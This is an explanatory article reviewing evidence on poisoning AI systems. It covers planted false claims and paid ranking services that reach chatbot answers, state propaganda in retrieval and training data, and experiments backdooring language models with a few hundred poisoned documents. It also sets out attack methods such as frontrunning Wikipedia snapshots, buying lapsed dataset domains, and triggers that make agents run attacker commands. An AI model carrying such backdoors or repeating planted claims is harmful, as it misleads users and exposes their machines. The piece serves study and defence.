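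A citation like this would be valuable to an attacker because it puts a claim on a page the attacker could not have written on directly. A careful AI system might give little weight to blog posts and preprints, but for 16 months it could also have found bixonimania in a peer-reviewed study of real patients. It is unclear whether any chatbot relied on the *Cureus* paper. The route is also slow and depends on luck, since Osmanovic Thunström's team couldn't make anyone cite its work.

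In May 2026, a widely shared thread on social media falsely claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. AI Central traced the number to OpenAI's estimate of the total number of health-related questions ChatGPT receives each day. The number of people who received a false diagnosis of bixonimania is unknown.

### False references that nobody planted

Many false references in medical papers were not planted by hoaxers. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same team's earlier audit of the open-access papers in PubMed Central, a public archive of biomedical research. The audit flagged thousands of references as suspected fabrications. They had plausible titles and author names, but the papers didn't exist, and their identifiers led to unrelated work. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references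 were fabricated.

The likely explanation is that a language model hallucinated the references and an author pasted them in. The paper cites an estimate that 89% of the biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 show signs of being written with a language model's help. The team couldn't tell from published papers which model had produced a reference, so they also asked 26 models to supply references for passages of biomedical text. This let them distinguish models that invent papers from those that cite real papers with the wrong details.

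The reference to bixonimania, by contrast, led to a paper that existed and made the claim, because somebody had written it for that purpose. A false statement in a chatbot's answer may instead have spread from paper to paper without anyone intending it, so counting every such statement as an attack could overstate the number of attacks. The *Cureus* paper could contain both planted and accidental errors, since two of its three irrelevant references apparently had nothing to do with the hoax.

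Jokes and honest mistakes can also end up in AI answers without anyone intending it. When Google introduced AI Overviews, the feature advised one user to mix glue into the cheese to keep it on a pizza, apparently based on an old forum joke. This wasn't data poisoning, because the joker was writing for other people, but it showed would-be attackers how little it took to get a false claim into an AI answer.

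### Rankings for sale

Sellers have the clearest motive for planting false answers, and in China they can hire someone to do it. On 15 March 2026 the country's annual consumer-rights gala, a television programme that exposes dishonest business practices, showed how an industry insider invented a fitness-tracking wristband with impossible specifications and used special software to generate more than ten articles about it. Within days, two AI models were ranking it highly. This account comes from Caixin Global's English summary of its article on the trade. The summary is labelled as AI-generated, so the details deserve some caution.

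Planting the wristband took many articles, whereas Germain had needed only one page. According to CGTN, which belongs to the state media group behind the gala, vendors usually have software write misleading articles in bulk, then post them through many accounts. An AI system that compares these sources finds that they agree. Li Chaozhuo, a cybersecurity professor cited by Caixin Global, points out that the model can't reliably distinguish agreement between websites from a real consensus.

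The demonstration is more impressive if the programme asked the two models a general question, such as which fitness wristbands are best, because the ten fake articles would then have had to compete with reviews of established brands. A search for the wristband's invented features would have turned up little besides the fake articles. Caixin Global also mentions Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to skew a model's outputs, but that research is about training, which is too slow to explain the wristband's rise.

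The programme's other evidence is mostly sales talk. One vendor claimed it could get a client's product into the top three on almost any AI platform and that it had served more than 200 clients in a year. According to CGTN, some vendors also offer to plant false information about a client's competitors.

Caixin Global describes a more specialised service for listed companies. Before an earnings release, the company, its public relations firm and a GEO vendor meet to decide what chatbots should tell investors. The vendor checks how chatbots currently answer likely questions, then writes material that favours the company's version and posts it on platforms that AI systems search. The service costs about 50,000 yuan a quarter or 20,000 to 30,000 yuan a month. Vendors guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask an AI about the earnings will see the tailored version.

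It's hard to see how a vendor could know this. Vendors can't see other people's conversations, so the figure presumably comes from questions they asked the chatbots themselves, and they can choose easy ones. The sources cited by the products in Martinez's survey also change a lot from day to day, so a stable 90% is unlikely without constant work. The prices and client numbers, if true, are decent evidence that companies will pay for this, but much weaker evidence of what they get for their money. GEO also includes honest work, such as making a page clearer, and some of the 200 clients may have bought only that.

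Outside China, the evidence is more scattered. Germain found AI reviews of a medical product that were based on a fake study its maker had put online, and AI financial advice drawn from sponsored articles. Unlike his hot-dog page, these were real cases in which a company stood to gain and a user could get hurt. Moderators of Reddit's supplement forums have noticed that Reddit is a target too, but they see only the comments and can't tell whether an AI system ever repeated them.

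Microsoft's February 2026 study, "AI Recommendation Poisoning", shows that ordinary businesses try to poison AI systems' memory, but it doesn't show whether their attempts work.

### Fake support numbers and a fake death

In December 2025 the security company Aurascape reported that scammers had been planting fake customer-support numbers for AI systems to find, in YouTube descriptions and on official websites they had hijacked. A phone number suits this attack because it is short enough to fit in a snippet and nothing about the digits looks false. The victim only has to ring the number in the answer, without visiting a suspicious website.

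Most people who plant content cannot publish on official sites, but a scammer who hijacks one can post text under its official address. A system that favours such addresses would then favour the scammer's text too.

Dark Sourcery, a campaign that became public in September 2026, used PDFs and pictures as well as posts. Spreading a claim over several formats gives a search more chances to find it, and deleting the posts wouldn't remove the other copies. Reports of such campaigns often come from security companies, which see real attacks that academics don't. These companies also sell protection against the attacks, so they have a reason to publish the most alarming examples. A screenshot of an AI answer containing a scammer's phone number is good evidence that the attack can work, but the number of people who lost money would be a much better measure of its importance.

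The members of r/poisonAI who spread the false story of Donald Trump's death from rabies in June 2026 were protesters with nothing to sell. Their hoax fits the rule about obscure questions even though few people get more coverage than Trump, because the question of whether he had died of rabies was obscure until they raised it. News sites don't publish articles denying deaths that nobody has claimed, so a search for Trump and rabies would mostly have found the hoax. DuckDuckGo's Search Assist could have avoided the mistake only by checking something else, such as whether Trump had appeared in public since. Any invented event about a famous person has this advantage, at least until journalists notice it.

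The protesters also worked as a group. Together, their posts and the fake local news site could pass for independent confirmation, much like the articles about the wristband. Search Assist is the only product known to have presented the story as fact, and it is unclear for how long.

### The failures that go unreported

Failed attempts to plant false answers make dull stories, so they are less likely to be reported. Notopoulos's failed attempt was reported mainly because it was funny, and Claude's resistance to the hot-dog page because other chatbots repeated its false claims. Companies that paid a GEO vendor and got nothing have little reason to announce it, and scammers don't publish their results.

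This makes it impossible to work out a success rate from the known cases. Suppose the press reports ten planted claims that reached AI answers. The same ten reports could result from 20 attempts or from 5,000. If there were 20, half succeeded and the problem is severe. If there were 5,000, 0.2% succeeded, and most sellers would do better to spend their money elsewhere.

The researchers in the previous section's laboratory studies counted their failures, but they gave their planted texts advantages that a stranger on the open web wouldn't have. The field cases took place under real conditions, but in most of them nobody counted the failures. Measuring the success rate under real conditions would require planting many false claims on the web, on questions of varying obscurity, and reporting every result. Academics have ethical reasons not to do this, and a seller who did would probably keep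 the results private.

Germain recalls a study that comes closer to giving a rate. In it, about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to questions about the best product of some kind cited a blog post where a company had ranked itself first. If that's accurate, companies often get self-serving pages into AI answers to questions that customers really ask. But the figure measures self-promotion rather than false answers, and some of those companies may well deserve first place.

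## Are state propaganda sites changing what chatbots say?

State propaganda gets into chatbot answers, mainly when someone asks about a claim that reliable outlets have ignored and the chatbot searches the web. It is harder to tell whether propaganda has also changed the models themselves. Researchers have good evidence that Chinese official media has done so, but none yet for the Russian websites that drew attention to the problem.

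### The Pravda network and its missing readers

Those websites belong to the Pravda network, which is unrelated to the Russian newspaper of the same name. Yevgeny Shevchenko, the founder of an IT company in Crimea, created the network. Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024. Viginum found that the oldest sites dated from 2013 and that the first ones under the Pravda name appeared in June 2023, aimed at Western countries that supported Ukraine. The sites collect material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), and do no reporting of their own.

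By March 2025 the network was targeting 49 countries through 150 domains, according to a report by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit organisation, put the network's output at more than 10,000 articles a day, or 3.6 million a year. This is probably an underestimate because, as The Daily Declaration (2025) notes, the sample left out some of the most active sites. Yet few people read the network's output. One English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month, and the 67 Telegram channels linked to the network averaged 43 followers each.

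The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) describes largely identical, automated pages and concludes that the network "appears to be set up to flood" language models. The Project inferred that the intended readers were machines. It called this practice LLM grooming, meaning the mass publication of propaganda with the stated or suspected aim of having language models absorb it. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the Project's researchers wrote only of a "potential intent". A later investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), calls the intent almost certain.

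The network's output and tiny readership are well documented, but researchers have only inferred its purpose. The owners could be publishing because a sponsor pays by volume, or they could be continuing without any clear plan because automated copying costs so little. DFRLab points out that the sites give crawlers a directory of their pages, which makes the pages easy to collect, but ordinary news sites do the same so that search engines can find theirs.

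There is better evidence that a different Russian organisation, a sanctioned Moscow firm called the Social Design Agency, intends to influence AI systems. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* describes 73 leaked documents from the firm that Bloomberg reviewed in June 2026. They set out a plan for Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks, meant partly to shape what AI systems later learn about the war in Ukraine. The documents don't explain why Shevchenko built his network or show that the method works.

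### NewsGuard's rising numbers

In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers. One question was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" The Ukrainian president had not banned Donald Trump's social network, but six of the ten chatbots confirmed the claim, according to The Daily Declaration.

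NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% of the time in August 2025. The audits covered false claims about the news in general, so they don't measure how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda. NewsGuard attributes the increase to web search. In 2024 the chatbots declined to answer 31% of the questions, often because the events were too recent for them to know about, whereas in 2025 they answered every question using whatever their searches found.

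NewsGuard sorts answers into false claims, refusals and debunks, so the same figures also imply that the share of debunks rose from 51% to 65%. The "fail rate" in NewsGuard's monthly reports, which adds refusals to false claims, fell from 49% to 35%. Because the chatbots stopped refusing to answer, they became more likely both to mislead users and to correct them.

The size of the rise also depends on the month chosen. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a false-claim rate of only 20% for July 2025, when the audit covered 11 chatbots. A comparison ending in July instead of August would have shown almost no rise since 2024.

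### One set of answers, five rates

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, using four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Five questions came from false stories identified by NewsGuard, three concerned well-known claims that the mainstream press had debunked, and five closely matched details found only in pro-Kremlin sources, such as 13 supposed Pentagon bioweapons laboratories in Armenia.

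The researchers published their questions and counts, so it is possible to work out several rates from the same answers:

| What one counts | Answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A Pravda link used to support a false claim | 4 of 416 | 1% |
| Any support for a false claim | 21 of 416 | 5% |
| Any link to a Pravda site | 34 of 416 | 8% |
| Any link to a Pravda site, Copilot only | 28 of 104 | 27% |
| The same, without the three well-known claims | 28 of 80 | 35% |

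A journalist could accurately report any of these figures. The 5% is closest to what NewsGuard measured, and the 27% is most relevant to Copilot users.

Most of the answers that linked to Pravda did not endorse its claims, so counting links overstates the damage. But links in answers that debunk a claim can still do harm. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without supporting the false claim, about a third presented its pages as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly flagged a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

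The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap between 5% and 33%. Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and required a yes or no, whereas NewsGuard asked why he had banned it, which prompts the chatbot to explain something that never happened. Questions can also become less useful as tests over time, because auditing a false claim can create the reliable coverage that was missing. In an informal check in November 2025, described by UTS (2025), an Australian university, both ChatGPT and Copilot rejected the Truth Social claim and another from NewsGuard's list, and linked to fact-checkers.

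### The Demos report and its critics

In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published *GEO for Geopolitics*, a study of a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation poses as a human rights group, but its founder was Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenaries. The US and the EU have sanctioned it. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that the researchers took 50 narratives from ten of the foundation's articles and wrote questions about them in English, German and French for five models. The narratives made lurid claims, such as that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products.

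Of 3,000 answers, 16.6% endorsed the operation's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without telling the user about the sanctioned source, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. An answer could leave out the sanctions and still say nothing false, so the first two figures together don't show that nearly half the answers contained propaganda.

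The harshest criticism comes from flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG*, which objects that the researchers wrote leading questions about made-up stories and then presented the answers as a public threat. This weakens any claim about ordinary users, because few of them will ask about stories such as corpses in meat products, but the study still shows how the models responded to such questions.

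The blog's objection to the evidence of intent is stronger. Carl Miller, the lead researcher, writes in *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) that 98% of the operation's audited pages allowed AI crawlers to extract unlimited text. The report treats a tag that permits excerpts of any length as a strong signal of deliberate targeting. But according to flyingpenguin, a standard WordPress plugin adds this tag by default, and the tag also appears on Demos's own release page and the Euronews article about the report. If so, the tag provides almost no evidence of what the Russians intended.

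Another criticism in the blog is that Demos never checked whether the models had learned the claims in training. Miller calls the effect "RAG poisoning" and notes that the answers contained 437 different links to the operation's content. The links make retrieval the more likely source of the claims in many answers, though a link doesn't prove that the claim came from the linked page.

Demos also tested models that most people don't use. OpenAI replied that the study's GPT-4.1 Mini had since been retired and had been available only to developers, never in ChatGPT. Mistral similarly distinguished its raw model from its finished product. The 16.6% figure therefore doesn't reliably show what a ChatGPT user would have seen in the summer of 2026.

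### A fairer test, with better results

The most informative audit so far is NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which the American broadcaster carried out with NewsGuard in July. Six popular chatbots, all with web access, answered one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. They debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time, even though NPR counted muddled answers as failures. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise.

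NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. It counted a chatbot answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all, and a search page only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than search pages. The AI summaries above search results failed more often, and Bing's failed to debunk most of the claims for which they appeared. Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative, which is fair, but NPR used the same questions for chatbots and search engines.

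| Audit | Questions | What counts as a bad answer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 Pravda stories | Repeats the false claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions, mostly on obscure claims | Supports the false claim | 5% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims on all news topics | Repeats the false claim | 35% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 narratives from one sanctioned group, in three languages | Endorses the claim or treats it as legitimate | 16.6% |
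| NPR, July 2026 | 15 state narratives, each with a neutral and a leading question | Anything short of a clear debunk | About 25% |

The figures in the last column can't be read as a trend, because the claims, chatbots and scoring rules all changed. Results also vary by language, and NPR tested only English. A seven-language audit by Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, found fail rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese. Those rates include refusals, but the chatbots also made more false claims in both languages than in English.

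### Data voids or grooming?

Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots cite Pravda because of data voids, or gaps in reliable coverage, and that successful grooming had little to do with it. The three well-known claims produced no Pravda links, while the five most obscure questions produced 20 and NewsGuard's five produced 14. The researchers argue that if grooming worked, the links would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

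This is good evidence about where Pravda appears in chatbots' answers, but weaker evidence against grooming, because links show what a search returned and don't show what a model learned in training. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, and it never linked to Pravda. Those answers might have come from other websites, from training or from hallucination. The researchers say they can't fully rule out hallucination, but they think several chatbots are unlikely to make up the same thing.

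A data void and a propaganda campaign can also work together. A chatbot finds few pages on a subject because of the void, and some of those pages belong to Pravda because the network publishes so much. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network doesn't seem to be targeting voids, since it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that publishes 10,000 articles a day will fill many voids even if it doesn't target them.

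The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, investigated how chatbots surface Russian state media in October 2025 and also found them citing the Pravda network. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) treats the two explanations as compatible, describing LLM grooming as something hostile states may attempt by targeting data voids. ISD's subject is broader than NewsGuard's because it includes chatbots citing state outlets accurately, for example to report what the Kremlin announced.

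Part of the dispute is over what "grooming" means. The American Sunlight Project's release on its report warned of propaganda in training data. McKenzie Sadeghi, who worked on the March 2025 audit at NewsGuard, now defines grooming by what AI systems "retrieve and synthesize", so a Pravda page on a topic with few other sources would count. By that definition, grooming sometimes works, mostly on questions that few people ask. Consistent with this, a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, cited by NPR, found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

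Retrieved propaganda can change a model's answer. In an experiment reported in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave models articles from different countries' state media and asked who owned disputed territories. The answers shifted towards the claims of the country whose articles the model was given. The shift was strongest with English-language articles, which governments mostly write for foreigners.

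### Has propaganda entered the models themselves?

So far, the evidence shows only that articles from the Pravda network have been collected in web archives. DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny part of an archive with billions of pages, and developers filter it before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for instance, describes a multilingual model whose developers removed Russian state propaganda from its training data.

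DFRLab also tested what a model had memorised. It gave the opening of an article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and checked whether the model produced the rest. The model completed an article by the state broadcaster RT about supposed American biolabs in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, another propaganda site, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The team couldn't run a useful test on Pravda, because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda pages existed.

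DFRLab's statement that training data "has already been compromised" is stronger than its results on Pravda support. The failure to recover anything from Reliable Russian News also gives reason to doubt its prediction that the 40,000 pages will "almost certainly skew" future answers. But text can influence a model even if the model can't reproduce it, so that failure doesn't prove the pages had no effect.

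The evidence of influence is much stronger for China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compared a public training dataset with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. It found long matching passages in 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese-language documents, about 41 times the number of documents that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the copies in the dataset.

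The researchers then trained Llama 2 13B, a small open model, on more Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics had a weaker effect, as did ordinary Chinese web text, so the extra Chinese text alone doesn't explain the result. The original model had been trained on little Chinese, which probably made its answers easier to change than those of a large commercial model. But commercial chatbots also gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries, chatbots described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

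Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional, a side effect of controlling what a country's media publish, and they don't call it an attack. Li and colleagues found conditions that could strengthen it. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in a large training collection and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, though these totals include independent public broadcasters. In English the share was only 0.19% in 2025. Among those English state-media pages, the proportion from state-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. It rose sharply at the end, mainly because independent broadcasters had started to block crawlers.

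### How to tell training from retrieval

An audit could separate the effects of training data from those of web search by asking the same model the same neutral questions with search on and off. It would also need a control set of similar false claims that the researchers made up and never published, to measure how often the model simply agrees with a question.

Suppose a chatbot repeats 20% of Pravda's claims with search on. If it repeats 3% with search off, and also accepts 3% of the unpublished claims, retrieval explains nearly all of the repetition. If it repeats 12% with search off and still accepts only 3% of the unpublished claims, it has probably absorbed some of the propaganda in training. The researchers could check this with claims that first appeared after the model's training data ended. With search off, the chatbot should accept those at the same rate as the unpublished ones.

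Even this wouldn't show that Pravda was responsible, because the network copies its articles from sources that may also be in a model's training data or search results. To test retrieval, researchers could remove the Pravda pages from the search results and ask the chatbot again. If it gave the same false answer because it found the claim on RT instead, the Pravda pages would have made no difference to the answer. To test training, researchers would need to compare two copies of a model, one trained with the Pravda pages and one without.

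## How much planted text does it take to change the model itself?

About 250 documents are enough to teach a model with up to 13 billion parameters to react to a secret trigger. Getting a model to accept a false claim probably takes much more text if people already write about the subject, but researchers have measured this less thoroughly. Their experiments compare a model trained with the planted text to one trained without it, a comparison that is still missing for Pravda.

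### Getting into the training set

Most papers on training poisoning assume that the attacker can alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider with little money could do so.

One attack, split-view poisoning, works on large collections of captioned pictures such as LAION-400M. Partly for copyright reasons, the maintainers publish a list of web addresses and captions instead of the pictures themselves, and each developer downloads the pictures from those addresses. But domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and then anyone can buy them and put different pictures at the old addresses. Developers who download the collection after that get the buyer's pictures with the original captions.

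In 2023, $60 would have bought enough lapsed domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. A newer collection, COYO-700M, was vulnerable on the day it came out, because its maintainers had spent nearly a year gathering addresses and some of the domains had lapsed by then. Carlini and colleagues bought a few domains from each collection and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned (they served an error message instead). They looked for signs of earlier attacks and found none. The maintainers of six collections have since published digital fingerprints of the pictures, so developers can detect a swap.

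The $60 price doesn't apply to the text that chatbots learn from. Common Crawl, for instance, stores copies of the pages themselves, so buying a domain later doesn't change those copies. For text, Carlini and colleagues proposed frontrunning, in which the attacker edits a page just before somebody takes a snapshot of it.

Their example was Wikipedia. Developers normally train on the snapshots it publishes, because it forbids them to crawl the live site. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but a false edit that is live when the snapshot software copies the article stays in that snapshot even after it is removed from the site. The software copies articles in a predictable order, so the researchers could usually estimate to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. They made no edits themselves, but used 18 months of edit records to estimate that 6.5% of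 well-timed edits to English Wikipedia would last long enough to be copied. For the other languages they examined, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%.

The 6.5% that Zou and colleagues cited in PoisonedRAG is the average chance that one well-timed edit gets into the snapshot, though it is easy to misread as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could control. To corrupt 6.5% of Wikipedia, an attacker would have to edit every article, and Carlini and colleagues expect that bans and limits on editing would prevent anything on that scale. An attacker who needed only 250 poisoned articles would have to make about 3,850 edits (250 ÷ 0.065), which is a lot of vandalism for one snapshot but much less far-fetched.

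An attacker can also publish pages and wait for a crawler, which was enough to get Pravda's articles into Common Crawl. Passing the filters that developers apply before training may be harder. Experiments that measure how much poisoned text is needed usually put it straight into the training set, so their figures refer to documents that get past the filters.

### The dose for a trigger

Researchers used to state the amount of poisoned text as a share of the training data. For example, Yiming Zhang (not the Tingwei Zhang of the Reddit experiments), Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data in most of their experiments for *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). At that rate, an attacker would have to plant billions of tokens to poison the largest models, so those models looked fairly safe.

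*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) challenged this way of counting. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of computing power, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each began with a snippet of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

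The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. With 250, the models wrote gibberish when the trigger was present and normal text when it wasn't. The researchers measured the gibberish with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and treated a rise of 50 as noticeable damage. By the end of training, the rise was more than 200.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Dividing that by the size of the training set gives the poisoned share:

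| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 520 billion (not tested) | 11 trillion | 0.000004% | about 6.5 million |

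If an attacker needed to plant 0.1% of the training data, using more training data would itself be a defence, since the last column rises from thousands of documents to millions. But if 250 documents are enough at any size, a bigger training set doesn't help the defender and gives the attacker more places to publish. The last row uses the estimate of training text that Vassilev and colleagues cite. A model of that size would be 40 times as large as the biggest one in the experiment, so whether 250 documents would still be enough is a guess.

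Two further tests suggest that adding clean text does little to weaken a trigger. Souly and colleagues trained their 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the same number of poisoned documents had a similar effect. They also continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, using poisoned examples that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the new data.

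### Smaller doses in fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. Teaching it to switch to German in more than 80% of tests took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

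They fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results, in which n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones:

success rate = (2 ÷ n)^(0.9^β)

According to this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 32 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 37 in a set of 100,000, so an attacker needs only about five more when there is a hundred times as much clean data. The real runs needed more poisoned examples than the formula predicts, so it is useful only for the trend, and the researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same points.

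The number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as the amount of clean data changes, but other factors can change it a good deal. When the researchers changed the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the parameters, the number that GPT-3.5 needed went from 20 to 90. Concentrating the poison at the start of fine-tuning usually made the attack fail, because the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. There is no reason to expect exactly 250 documents to work for a different behaviour or a different company's training process.

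Caixin Global mentioned this research in its article about the invented wristband, and the finding has been widely repeated without its conditions. Nolan (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that a few malicious files can teach a model to behave "in unexpected or harmful ways" when a specific phrase triggers it. The 250 documents made models produce gibberish, while the harmful behaviour came from fine-tuning, where the attacker needs access to a much more closely guarded dataset. Anthropic's own summary limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour.

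### Does the poison survive later training?

The models that learned to write gibberish were raw models, which do little more than continue a text. Before release, a developer gives such a model post-training, which uses fine-tuning to make it helpful and get it to refuse harmful requests. A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if it survives post-training.

Souly and colleagues ran a small test of whether the backdoor survives further training in the models that switched to German. They trained the models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for the safety training that would correct real misbehaviour. The backdoor almost disappeared in Pythia, while in GPT-3.5, 50 to 100 such examples weakened it a lot without removing it. They say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack, from planted text to a finished product. The test also somewhat favoured removal, because the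 new examples dealt with exactly the behaviour that the poison had taught, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't choose examples so well.

Zhang and colleagues had already tested a process closer to how models are really trained. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then put the models through post-training based on Meta's for Llama 3. Three of their four attacks survived the post-training. One trigger still made some models write gibberish in response to up to 100% of prompts, and another made them repeat their confidential instructions. False claims planted without a trigger also still affected the models' answers. The gibberish attack worked even with 0.001% of the text poisoned, or 1 million tokens, which is comparable to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

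The fourth attack, which was meant to make the models answer harmful requests when they saw a trigger, failed. By the researchers' measure, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made them write incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models were perhaps too weak to learn something so complicated. If so, a more capable model could be easier to poison.

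A new experiment supports that idea. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The poison, which was only in the web text, taught the models that a certain signal called for a command that would let the attacker run any program on the user's machine. The signal was either a string of rare characters or a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in an employee's ordinary request without the attacker's help.

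With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the file-path trigger worked on 13.1% of requests in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Post-training barely changed the backdoor. In the largest model, the rate was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. The rare-character trigger worked on only 10.5% of requests in the largest model.

Hu and colleagues measured these rates by giving the agent each request 32 times and counting a success if it produced the attacker's command at least once. If every request had the same chance on each try, a rate of 92.7% would correspond to about 8% per try. Some requests are surely easier than others, so the true average per try is higher than 8%, but it could still be far below 92.7%. Counting this way is reasonable for an agent that will meet the trigger many times, but it means these rates aren't directly comparable with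 those in other papers, which don't allow 32 tries.

The dose was also large. In a training set of 100 billion tokens, 0.1% is 100 million tokens, nearly 240 times as much as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues had some success with the largest model at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens. So a small dose can survive realistic post-training, but the 92.7% result required a large one.

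All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the higher success rates must come from model size. This may help explain why Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed constant. Their larger models were trained on more clean text, which might weaken the poison slightly, but they probably also learned faster from a few examples. If the two effects roughly cancel, the number stays the same. It is unclear whether they would still cancel in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, and results from a 4-billion-parameter agent don't show that either.

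### What ordinary tests miss

Developers check a new model with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. These questions are very unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Zhang and colleagues likewise couldn't tell their gibberish models from clean ones when they left out the trigger.

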